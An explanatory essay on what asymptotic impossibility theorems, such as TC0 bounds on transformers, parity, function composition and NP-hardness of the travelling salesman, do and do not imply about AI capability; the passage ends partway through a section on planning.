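# What asymptotic impossibility results do and do not say about AI capability

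## What an asymptotic impossibility result states

Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time, memory or other resources a computing task needs. Most of its theorems are asymptotic, meaning that they describe how this need grows as the task's input gets longer without limit. An asymptotic impossibility result is a theorem of this kind proving that no machine of a given type can do a given task correctly on inputs of every length.

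Theorists have proved such results about computers in general and about idealised versions of the transformer, the neural network behind current language models. AI sceptics often cite them as limits on what deployed systems can do. The mathematics is mostly undisputed, but people disagree about whether it implies such limits. Judging that takes a few concepts from a first course in the theory of computation.

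### How costs grow

Complexity theorists write $n$ for the length of the input and count steps as a function of $n$. If $n$ guests at a party all shake hands with one another, there are $n(n-1)/2$ handshakes, which is $O(n^2)$, pronounced "big-O of n squared". A function $f(n)$ is $O(g(n))$ when there are constants $c$ and $n_0$ such that $f(n) \le c \cdot g(n)$ for every $n \ge n_0$. The definition ignores constant factors and all inputs shorter than $n_0$. An algorithm that takes $1000n$ steps therefore has a lower asymptotic running time than one that takes $n^2$, although the $n^2$ algorithm takes fewer steps on every input shorter than 1,000.

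An algorithm gives an upper bound on the resources a task needs. A lower bound is a proof that no machine of a stated kind can do the task with less than a certain amount. For example, finding the largest of $n$ numbers by comparing them in pairs takes at least $n-1$ comparisons, because every number except the largest must be the smaller one in at least one of them. Few lower bounds are that easy to prove, because the proof has to cover every possible algorithm, including the ones nobody has thought of. For most interesting tasks, the best known lower bound is far below what the best known algorithm uses.

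Matrix multiplication is a rare case where the best known method now matches the proven limit. Multiplying two $n \times n$ tables of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about $n^3$ steps. Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969, others kept lowering the exponent, and OpenAI brought it down to 2.25 in October 2026. A month later OpenAI proved that no arithmetic circuit, meaning a method that uses only arithmetic operations on the entries, can achieve a lower exponent. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with fellow theorist Lance Fortnow, recalls in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had been ready to believe 2.25 was optimal if it stood for a few weeks, but that it had never occurred to him that someone might prove it.

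### Hard inputs, hard problems and unsolvable ones

Two inputs of the same length can require very different amounts of computation. The worst case is the amount required by the hardest input of a given length. The average case is the average amount over a stated distribution of inputs, and it can change greatly with the distribution. For example, finding one card in an unsorted pile of $n$ takes $n$ looks in the worst case, when the card is at the bottom, and about $n/2$ in the average case, if the card is equally likely to be anywhere. A theorem that mentions no distribution is almost always about the worst case.

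Theorists call a running time polynomial if it is $O(n^k)$ for some fixed $k$, and treat "polynomial" as a rough synonym for "fast". P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one per pair, but Fortnow writes that nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible group.

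A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. The friendship problem is NP-hard, and so are colouring a map with three colours and finding the shortest tour of a list of cities. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves any of these both quickly and exactly on all inputs, which is equivalent to believing that P differs from NP, but nobody has proved it.

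A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can solve it for every input, however long the algorithm runs. The standard example is the halting problem. No program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, though many individual programs are easy to classify.

### The transformer as a computing device

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and sends all the lists through a stack of layers. For every position in the input, each layer computes a weighted mixture of the numbers at earlier positions, a step called attention, and then does a small separate calculation. The model processes all positions at the same time, and the number of layers stays the same whether the prompt has ten tokens or a hundred thousand. One run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces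 one output token. The model adds that token to its input and runs again to produce the next.

A model that answers immediately computes its first token in a single pass. Current models usually write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, first. Its tokens become input to every later pass, so they serve as scratch paper. Deployed products add other resources, such as a tool for running code, a store of notes, or other models to consult. A "system" is the model together with all of these, and its token budget is the largest number of tokens it may read and write on one task.

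Theorists compare what a single pass can do with what a shallow circuit can do. The circuit is made of gates arranged in layers, and each gate takes bits from the input or earlier layers and outputs one bit. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, and other gates compute AND, OR and NOT. As the input gets longer, the number of gates may grow up to a polynomial limit, but the number of layers must stay fixed. The problems that such circuits can solve make up the class TC0.

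A two-layer circuit of threshold gates can determine whether an odd number of its $n$ input bits are 1, for any $n$. The first layer has $n$ gates, and gate $k$ outputs 1 if at least $k$ of the inputs are 1. (A majority gate can do this if it also receives some constant inputs.) If $m$ inputs are 1, gates 1 to $m$ output 1 and the rest output 0. A gate in the second layer then adds the outputs of the odd-numbered gates and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones, and the total is 1 if $m$ is odd and 0 if it is even.

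Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the task is to read a list of $n$ shuffles, each of which may rearrange the cups in any way, and say where the ball ends up. A circuit can do this by combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 shuffles and twenty for a million. Circuits whose depth grows this way, with the logarithm of the input length, define the class NC1. If TC0 differs from NC1, as most theorists believe, no circuits of fixed depth and polynomial width can track the ball through every list of every length. Standard theoretical transformers that answer in one pass fall inside TC0, so the same limit would apply to them.

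### The form of the theorem

With the particulars removed, a typical impossibility result looks like this, where $f(x)$ stands for the right answer on input $x$:

$$\forall M \in C \;\; \exists n_0 \;\; \forall n \ge n_0 \;\; \exists x \text{ of length } n : \; M(x) \neq f(x)$$

In words, for every machine $M$ in the class $C$, there is a length $n_0$ beyond which $M$ gives a wrong answer on at least one input of each length. Some theorems, including the one about the cups, have a slightly weaker conclusion, that $M$ makes errors at infinitely many lengths but not necessarily at every length past a threshold. A reader can misread this kind of statement in five places.

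The theorem applies only to machines in the class $C$. A transformer that writes a reasoning trace is a different machine from the same transformer answering at once. Results in complexity theory often have this kind of restriction. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP differs from VNP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes as the algebraic analogue of P versus NP. They showed that no polynomial-size circuit can compute the permanent of an $n \times n$ table using only additions and multiplications. The permanent is the sum of the products formed by picking one entry from each row and column in every possible way. P versus NP remains open, partly because ordinary computers can do more with numbers than add and multiply them.

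Summaries can easily leave out the length $n_0$. It comes after $M$ in the formula, so it can differ from machine to machine, and many theorems give no value for it. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs circuits of size $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$, where the $\Omega$ marks a lower bound up to an unstated constant. This bound eventually outgrows every polynomial. But if the constant were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, it would not overtake $n^3$ until $n = 2^{27}$, a table with about 134 million rows.

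A machine fails at a given length if it gets at least one input of that length wrong. Ten shuffles of five cups can go in $120^{10}$ ways, about $6 \times 10^{20}$, and a machine that loses track of the ball in only one of them counts as failing at that length, just as a machine that guesses does. NP-hardness is also a worst-case property. Fortnow remarks in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-hard problems, and that a proof of hardness, once a reason to give up, is now a reason to try other approaches.

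Many results also depend on an unproven assumption. The most common is that P differs from NP, and results about transformers often assume that TC0 differs from NC1. Until recently, the Exponential Time Hypothesis was also widely used. It is the hypothesis that the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT, the problem of making a logical formula true when each of its clauses involves three variables, grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, dated 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that the hypothesis is false. A day later, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation, which an internal Claude model had found without human input. Every lower bound that rested on the hypothesis lost its support. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from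 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after the VP result, as he reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

The claimed refutation of ETH had no practical effect. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from OpenAI's own parameters that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables, far more than any computer could store. A proof that P equals NP could also have no practical effect, since it would not necessarily bring a shortcut fast enough to use, as Basu and Sabin (2026) note in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. A proof that P differs from NP would make many conditional theorems unconditional, but it would not change which class they cover, the input lengths at which they apply, or the fact that a single bad input can be enough to make them true.

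An impossibility result also concerns a particular resource. For the cup puzzle, that resource is serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the last. The puzzle seems to require serial depth even though it takes little total work, since a program can solve it in $n$ steps while remembering only a number from 1 to 5. Other theorems concern memory, arithmetic operations or training examples, and a machine that is short of one of these resources may have plenty of another.

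### Representing, learning and answering reliably

Even if a theorem doesn't rule out a transformer doing some task, training may not produce that transformer, and the trained model may not always get the task right. Theorists therefore distinguish expressivity, learnability and reliability. Expressivity is what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, whether or not anyone finds that setting. Learnability is whether training finds weights that do the task, using a feasible amount of data and computation. Reliability is how often a trained system is right on a stated set of inputs.

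There can be wide gaps between what a network can represent, what it learns, and what it does reliably. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) count about 33 years between the universal approximation theorem of 1989, which guaranteed that neural networks could represent any continuous function, and the arrival of ChatGPT. The theorem did not show how to find the weights. Even a model that has learned a task well can be unreliable. If it handles each shuffle of the cups correctly 99 times in 100, with independent errors, it gets through 100 shuffles without an error only about 37% of the time.

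An expressivity bound also limits what a network can learn, since training cannot find weights that do not exist. It implies much less about reliability, because a network that must err on some very long input may still be right on every input its users give it.

### Five kinds of sceptical argument

Sceptics seldom say which theorem, if any, their argument needs. Guerzhoy's (2026) workshop paper *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* distinguishes five possible meanings of the claim that language models cannot produce human-level language.

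The claim that AI cannot do a task might mean that the task is uncomputable, so that no computer of any design could do it. This claim needs an undecidability result. Guerzhoy puts in this category the physicist Roger Penrose's argument, made about AI in general, that Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what machines can reason about. The claim might instead mean that the task is computable but intractable, because the computation it needs grows too fast as the input gets larger. It then needs a complexity lower bound. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made an argument of this kind, that human thought has to solve the "frame problem", which is intractable in general. Fodor never claimed that people always solve the problem exactly, so Guerzhoy reads his argument as a "may be" rather than a "cannot". He holds that a "may be" is a conjecture, while a "cannot" requires a proof.

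A third possibility is that the task is unrepresentable, so that no setting of the model's weights performs it. Expressivity bounds such as those from TC0 bear on this claim, as does Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 proof that single-layer networks cannot compute certain functions. Guerzhoy also includes here the comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots", insofar as it likens them to n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words and cannot add two arbitrary integers. The task might instead be unlearnable, meaning that some network could do it but training would not find that network with any feasible amount of data. Finally, some sceptics hold that language use is not computation at all, so that expecting it of a computer is a category error, and no theorem about computation could settle that claim.

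Guerzhoy finds that a surprisingly large number of the arguments are about learnability, even when they sound like claims about what machines can compute or represent. One of his examples is Yann LeCun's contention that language models lack a model of the world. He finds so many partly because, when a sceptic claims that language models do not contain some mechanism, he treats it by default as a claim about learning. His reason is that universal approximation theorems suggest that networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms. Those theorems concern inputs of a fixed size and arbitrarily large networks, whereas the TC0 results concern one fixed network and inputs of every length. A sceptic who had long serial computations in mind could therefore fairly object to the reclassification. For most of the arguments Guerzhoy discusses, though, the rule seems reasonable.

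It also affects what counts as evidence. Mathematical proofs of unlearnability are scarce, and Guerzhoy disputes the best-known recent attempt, so most of the evidence comes from training models and seeing what they can do. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller took the failures of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as a sign that no model trained on text alone could complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, a larger model of the same design, could complete it that year.

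## Bounds for ever-longer inputs, applied to tasks of fixed size

People who cite an impossibility theorem against AI usually have a task of fixed size in mind, such as reviewing a contract or playing chess on an ordinary board. An asymptotic theorem by itself implies nothing about inputs of any particular length.

### The lookup table

For any length $N$, there are finitely many inputs of length $N$ or less, so a finite table can list each of them with its right answer. A machine that looks up its input in this table makes no mistakes up to length $N$. This holds for every problem, even an undecidable one, where the table exists although no single algorithm can fill it in for every $N$. This does not contradict an impossibility theorem, because a machine with a bigger table has a later threshold $n_0$.

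*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) describes an extreme version of this in circuit theory. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists use a different circuit for each input length. If these circuits can be chosen independently, a family of tiny circuits can solve some undecidable problems. For example, let a string of $n$ ones stand for the question of whether program number $n$ ever halts. Each length then has only one question, so its circuit just has to output a constant. Theorists exclude such families by requiring "uniformity", which means that a single program with limited resources can generate all the circuits.

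Most lookup tables are far too big to build. A table of the parity of every 100-bit string has $2^{100}$ rows, or about $10^{30}$. So the argument does not show that any task is feasible, only that a proof of infeasibility at a fixed size must contain actual numbers, including the constants that big-O notation omits. To find out whether a theorem limits a real model, one has to use the model's size to calculate the input length at which the theorem starts to apply.

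### Parity

The parity problem is to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A person can solve it by going through the string and remembering a single bit. But Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that one kind of transformer cannot solve it for strings of every length.

Each layer of a transformer has several attention units, called heads, that run in parallel. Hahn's proof concerns hard attention, in which each head copies from the single position with the highest score. Hahn showed that fixing a small fraction of the bits in the right way can limit the heads' attention to so few positions that the output depends on at most $c$ of the remaining bits, where $c$ does not grow with the length of the string. In a long enough string, at least one of the remaining bits therefore has no effect on the output. Flipping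 that bit changes the right answer but not the transformer's answer, so the transformer is wrong on one of the two strings.

Ordinary transformers use soft attention, in which a head takes a weighted average over many positions. For these transformers, Hahn proved the weaker result that changing one symbol in an input of length $n$ changes the network's final numbers by at most $O(1/n)$. Such a network might still always be right, but with less confidence as inputs get longer. Hahn explains that proving the stronger kind of result for soft attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

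The constants in these proofs are enormous. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 96 layers with 96 heads each. In the proof for hard attention, each layer raises the number of bits that may matter from $c$ to at least $c(2^c \cdot 96 + 1)$. That allows 193 bits after one layer and more than $10^{62}$ after two, so the proof does not show that a two-layer network makes an error on any string shorter than that. For soft attention, the $O(1/n)$ includes a constant factor of at least $96^{96} \cdot 4^{192}$, or about $10^{306}$, in a network of GPT-3's shape. Real networks may fail on much shorter inputs, but these theorems give no reason to expect it. Hahn likewise writes that for any limit on the input length, one can construct a transformer that is perfect up to that limit, and that his results need not be conclusive evidence about practical systems.

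Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, then built a two-layer transformer that gets parity right at every length. The first layer averages over all positions to get $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of 1s and $n$ is the string's length. Each position $i$ also carries the fraction $i/n$, and a small calculation compares the two fractions and marks only the position where $i = k$. In 10110, which has three 1s, that is position 3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones. The difference between the two heads' outputs is positive if the marked position is odd and negative if it is even. Chiang and Cholak tested the network on random strings of up to 1,000 bits, and it made no errors.

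Chiang and Cholak dropped the assumption of hard attention. A head that averages over all positions can count, which a head that copies from one position cannot do. Hahn's result for soft attention still applies to their network, since at 1,000 bits the probability it gives to "odd" is within a millionth of one half. Hahn's proof also assumes that every operation in the network is smooth. Chiang and Cholak broke this assumption by removing a tiny constant from the denominator of layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step, which lets the network be as confident as one likes at any length. Programmers always keep the constant, so this change has little practical use. Chiang and Cholak also could not get a transformer to learn parity from examples.

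Their network also needs a position code that depends on the total length $n$, which a model that processes text from left to right does not have at the early positions. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, removed this and the other artificial features of earlier constructions, but used two more layers. Their four-layer transformer uses soft attention, no layer normalisation, and position codes that do not depend on the length of the string.

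They also proved that no one-layer transformer can compute parity for inputs of every length. Their proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of length $n$. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity's average sensitivity is $n$. For any function a one-layer transformer computes, average sensitivity grows no faster than about $\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ordinary transformers, then, the proven limit on computing parity now applies only to networks with a single layer.

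### Constant depth and a million shuffles

The theorem that puts transformers inside TC0 applies more directly to real transformers, because it covers soft attention. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that every number inside the network has $O(\log n)$ bits, so one number can store a position in the input but not the whole input. Threshold circuits can do the arithmetic of one transformer layer in a fixed number of steps, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a constant-depth circuit can compute one forward pass. The result doesn't depend much on the precision assumption, since *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends it to far more precision than anyone could use in practice.

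Merrill and Sabharwal list problems that such transformers therefore cannot solve exactly on all inputs, if standard conjectures hold. These include solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. They add that the results are asymptotic, and that a transformer might easily solve the same problems when $n$ is small.

If TC0 differs from NC1, any given transformer that answers the cup puzzle in one pass will fail on some list of shuffles, but that list may have to be very long. A single layer could do one full round of combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs. At each position, attention would fetch the result stored a set distance back, and the layer's second step would look up the combination in a table. Five cups can be shuffled in 120 ways, which makes 14,400 pairs of shuffles. The second step of a GPT-3 layer has 49,152 units, enough for one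 unit per pair.

The twenty rounds for a million shuffles would therefore use 20 of GPT-3's 96 layers. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens, so at one token per shuffle, 11 rounds would have covered the longest list it could take in. Each round doubles the number of shuffles that a stored result covers, so with all 96 layers the method would reach lists of $2^{96}$ shuffles, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$. The theorem may well be true of this transformer, but nobody could ever write down a list long enough to make the transformer fail because it had too few layers.

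Merrill and Sabharwal's later paper, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), gives an exact figure of this kind for graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a network of points contains a path from one given point to another. Most theorists believe this problem is outside TC0. The construction works by repeated doubling, from paths of one step to paths of two, four, eight and so on. It needs $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers for $n$ points, which is 38 layers for a thousand points and 58 for a million. These figures cover only depth, and other resources, such as room in the prompt, could run out first. They also show only that such a transformer exists. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites one study in which leading language models were almost perfect on small graphs, and another in which transformers had more difficulty learning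 the task as the graphs grew.

Not every chain of steps has such a shortcut. Two shuffles combine into a single shuffle that takes no more space to write down than either of them. But suppose each step scrambles a 256-bit number in some complicated way. Combining two steps before the number is known would require a description of what they do together to each of about $10^{77}$ possible numbers. Unless the scrambling has some hidden structure, the only known method is to carry out the steps in order.

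Circuit evaluation is the standard example of a problem that seems to need many serial steps. The input is a wiring diagram of logic gates together with the input bits, and the task is to compute the output. The problem is P-complete, so a very fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem in P. Nobody knows such a method, and most theorists think none exists. When each step depends on earlier ones, the number of layers could limit what a network can compute in a single pass at ordinary sizes, perhaps at a few hundred steps or fewer. But a proof that TC0 differs from P would not establish this, because it would not give the length at which a 96-layer network first fails. Researchers have to measure how many serial steps real models can manage in one pass.

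### Composing two functions in one layer

A few bounds on transformers do come with explicit constants, and the best known is about function composition. Suppose that a prompt lists the mothers of $n$ people ("the mother of John is Helen") and then the professions of $n$ possible mothers ("Helen is a doctor"), and asks for the profession of John's mother. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single transformer layer cannot answer all such questions correctly if

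$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ is how many numbers each head outputs, and $p$ is the number of bits in each of them.

The proof counts bits. If there are also $n$ professions, there are $n^n$ possible lists of professions, so describing a list takes $n \log_2 n$ bits. In one layer, the position that produces the answer receives a weighted average from each head. The list of professions contributes $d$ sums to the numerator and one to the denominator, which makes $H(d+1)p$ bits over all heads. These sums cannot depend on who John's mother is, because that fact is elsewhere in the prompt and the layer processes all positions at once, so they must carry enough information to give the right answer for any mother. If $H(d+1)p$ is less than $n \log_2 n$, two different lists must produce the same sums, and for some choice of mother the layer will give the same answer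 for both lists when the right answers differ.

GPT-3 had 96 heads per layer, each with an output of 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the left side is $96 \times 129 \times 16 = 198{,}144$, and the right side first exceeds it at $n = 14{,}350$. At 32 bits the threshold is about 26,900. (Peng and colleagues call $d$ the "embedding dimension" in the theorem, but their definitions and proof use the output of one head. With GPT-3's full width of 12,288 instead, the threshold would be about 950,000.) A prompt with $n = 14{,}350$ has to list 28,700 facts, but GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 125 million parameters, had the same token limit, and its threshold of 1,218 would require a prompt with 2,436 facts.

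Current models accept much longer prompts, so a list of 28,700 facts could now fit. Past the threshold, the theorem gives a minimum error rate over random lists and questions, which is stronger than most such results, which show only that a bad input exists. If $R$ is the number of bits by which $n \log_2 n$ exceeds the layer's capacity, the layer is wrong with probability at least $R/(3n \log_2 n)$. For a layer of GPT-3's size at 16 bits and $n = 30{,}000$, this lower bound is about 18%.

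The theorem is hard to apply to language models because it covers only one layer. With two layers, the first can fetch the name of John's mother and the second can fetch her profession. Peng and colleagues remark that their argument also covers a prompt that lists many people's birthplaces and ends "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token. Language models routinely answer questions like that because they have more than one layer.

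In their introduction, Peng and colleagues write that language models cannot compose functions reliably and that this is an inherent weakness of the transformer. They are more careful in their discussion section, where they acknowledge that the result breaks down for multiple layers. They also report mistakes that language models of the time made with much smaller lists. Those mistakes are evidence about the models, but the theorem does not explain them because it does not apply at those sizes.

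Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended this kind of bound to any fixed number of layers, without relying on an unproven conjecture. They consider a chain of $L$ functions in which each step needs the result of the one before. A transformer with $L + 1$ layers can compute the chain with a small network, but one with $L$ layers cannot if $Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$, where $n$ is now the length of the prompt. This is a mathematical advance because it proves that adding one layer can greatly reduce the network size a task requires.

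With GPT-3's heads at 16 bits, $Hdp$ is 196,608. For two layers, the theorem's condition then requires a prompt of about $10^{1355}$ tokens. For 96 layers, the required prompt length has about $2 \times 10^{116}$ digits. The true thresholds may be far lower than the proof can establish, but the theorem does not establish a limit on any deployed model.

### Chess

Machines indisputably play chess well, and there is also a hardness result for the game. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess, generalised to $n \times n$ boards with correspondingly more pieces, is EXPTIME-complete. Any method for deciding who wins from every position must therefore take a number of steps that grows exponentially with some power of $n$. Unlike most hardness results, this one does not depend on an unproven assumption.

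Real chess has $n = 8$ and a finite number of legal positions, more than $10^{44}$, so the theorem does not apply to it. Programmers have built a lookup table that gives the result under perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer. In other positions, chess programs search ahead and estimate who is winning. They do not play perfectly, but they have played better than any human for about two decades.

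*Complexity no Bar to AI* uses chess to argue against Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft. Myhrvold wrote that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who can work at that frontier need never fear for lack of work. In the same passage he named chess and Go as the most impressive achievements of AI. The essay points out that those games are hard in the same sense that he thought would protect human mathematicians. The general version of a task can therefore be provably hard while machines surpass people at the version people care about. This may not happen with every hard problem, but a theorem about the general version cannot settle whether it will.

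### A bound that applies at a fixed size

Theorists sometimes prove limits on tasks of fixed size, and a lookup table cannot get around them. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* therefore goes too far when it claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human abilities. Much of its reasoning is sound, including its observation that hardness results are mainly about general methods and growing inputs.

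Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved a lower bound for inputs of a fixed size. It appeared in Stockmeyer's 1974 doctoral thesis and in a 2002 journal article, *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem in Logic*. The bound concerns a formal language for statements about whole numbers and finite sets of them, such as "for every finite set, there is a number that is not in it". An algorithm can decide whether any statement in this language is true, but a circuit that does so for all statements of up to 610 characters needs at least $10^{125}$ gates. Even if each gate were as small as a proton, the circuit would not fit in the known universe.

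This proof also relies on counting. There are far more yes-or-no functions on a few hundred bits than there are circuits of moderate size, so some of those functions need gigantic circuits. Short statements in this language can describe such a function. Stockmeyer and Meyer tracked every constant in the proof, so their theorem applies to statements of 610 characters rather than only to "sufficiently long" ones.

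The bound holds for any kind of hardware, including neural networks and brains. A lookup table for these statements exists, but a circuit containing it would need at least as many gates as the bound requires. The bound also applies to a computer that reuses the same hardware many times, because one can unroll its computation into a circuit with a copy of the machine for every step. No future system will decide every statement of that length correctly if the usual physical limits of the known universe apply to its size and running time.

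The theorem requires correctness on every statement. MONA, a program from Aarhus University, decides statements in the same language and has been efficient on many that engineers write to check hardware and software for errors. The statements engineers write for this purpose are a tiny and unusually orderly fraction of all those the language allows.

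## Worst-case hardness and the problems that arise in practice

Many NP-hard problems resemble the one MONA works on. No known fast method handles their worst inputs, but the inputs that arise in practice are often manageable.

### What NP-hardness rules out

If P differs from NP, NP-hardness rules out only algorithms that are both fast and exact on every input. A slow algorithm can be exact on every input, and may be quick enough at moderate sizes. A fast one can be exact on many inputs, such as those with some special structure, and fail on others. A fast algorithm can also return an answer for every input that may not be the best, sometimes with a guarantee of how far off it can be.

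Some problems don't allow even a guarantee of that kind unless P = NP. Suppose the "distances" on a map can be any numbers, and that some fast algorithm always finds a tour at most ten times as long as the shortest. Take any network of $n$ points, and give each existing link length 1 and each missing link a length of more than $10n$. The algorithm would then find a tour of length $10n$ or less exactly when the network has a tour that uses only its own links. Deciding whether such a tour exists is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm of this kind would mean that P = NP. The argument fails on real maps, where a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For such maps, Nicos Christofides published a fast method in 1976 that always comes within 50% of the shortest tour.

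### The travelling salesman

People who use the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities) to illustrate the limits of computers usually count the possible routes. In *Hallucination Stations*, a paper about the limits of language models, Sikka and Sikka (2025) use the formula $(n-1)!/2$ to get about $10^{17}$ routes for 20 cities. *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI is mathematically proven"), a Russian-language press article from October 2026, gives 2.4 quintillion combinations and a computing time of 77 years. The number of combinations is $20!$, which counts each tour 40 times, once for every starting city and direction. The 77 years assume a computer checking a billion combinations a second.

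An algorithm can find the shortest route without checking every possible route. In 1962, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method for doing this, and Richard Bellman published a closely related one the same year. Suppose two partial routes start in the same city, visit the same ten others and end in the same one of those ten. Any way of completing the trip adds the same distance to both, so the algorithm needs to keep only the shorter one. The other nine cities can come in 362,880 orders, and the algorithm stores only the length of the shortest resulting route. It computes these lengths for small sets of cities first and uses them to compute the lengths for larger sets.

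The Held-Karp algorithm takes on the order of $n^2 \cdot 2^n$ steps (Weisstein, *Held-Karp Algorithm*). For 20 cities that is about $4 \times 10^8$ steps, which take 0.4 seconds at a billion steps a second. Sikka and Sikka restrict their claim to checking a route without "precomputed bounds, heuristics, or other approximations". Held-Karp uses none of these, so the task does not require $10^{17}$ comparisons even under that restriction.

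The time and memory required still grow exponentially. At the same speed, 40 cities would take about 20 days and a table with about 44 trillion entries, and 60 cities would take more than 130,000 years. Bigger problems need methods that take advantage of the particular map. Lumley (2018), in *Most inaccurate media number ever?*, recounts that the Washington Post said a laptop would need 1,000 years for 22 cities. The mathematician William Cook replied that his iMac took 0.005 seconds.

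Cook's group at the University of Waterloo has since found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea (*Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*). The number of possible tours has more than 367,000 digits. Keld Helsgaun, who writes the leading heuristic program for the problem, found the tour a day after he received the data. Proving that it was the shortest took about 44 years of processor time over three months, according to the university's *korea81998 Computation*.

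The proof relaxes the problem by giving each link between two stops a value from 0 to 1, so a solution can use fractions of a link. The values of the links at each stop must add up to two, one for arriving and one for leaving. Every real tour satisfies these rules, so the shortest fractional solution can't be longer than the shortest tour. The program then raises this lower bound by adding rules that all real tours satisfy but the current fractional solution breaks. If the bound is still below the length of the best known tour, the program picks a link and splits the problem in two, with one subproblem for tours that use the link and one for tours that don't. The Korean proof needed 2,121 such subproblems.

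The largest instance the group has solved exactly is a tour of 119,614 stars, though University of Waterloo's *hyg119614* notes that it really splits into two problems, an inner core and an outer rim. The core alone has 109,399 stars and took 127.7 days of computing time, according to University of Waterloo's *hyg109399*. For 250,000 stars the group has a tour of 979,419.1 parsecs and a proof that no tour is more than 4.2 parsecs shorter. Its tour of 1.33 billion stars, listed in University of Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs*, is at most about 0.4% longer than the shortest.

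The number of stops is a poor guide to how much computing these proofs take. The proof for a tour of 49,687 British pubs took about 250 years of processor time, far more than for the Korean tour or the star tour, although both have more stops. The group had changed its strategy before the Korean computation, and wondered afterwards whether it had also been lucky. Over a wider range of sizes, though, computing time does grow steeply, as the theory leads one to expect. Cook estimated in 2018 that 1,000 processor-years might be enough for 100,000 points. Lumley points out that this is six trillion times the computing for a 22-city tour, for about 5,000 times as many points.

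### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In a simplified model, each amino acid either avoids water or does not, the chain lies on a grid, and the best fold has the most contacts between water-avoiding amino acids. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding the best fold on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard. The writer Ramez Naam, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, later used protein folding and the travelling salesman as examples of exponentially hard problems, and suggested that making an AI more intelligent might be another.

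In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins in a blind competition with a median score of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. This result is consistent with the hardness theorem, which covers every sequence that its model of folding allows, including artificial ones that encode packing puzzles. Evolution has kept sequences that fold reliably. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 known structures and from comparisons between related proteins, so it is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

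### Planning

Automated planning is the problem of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that it is PSPACE-complete in general. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP. A world described by fifty yes-or-no facts has about $10^{15}$ possible states, and in the worst case even the shortest plan passes through a large share of them.

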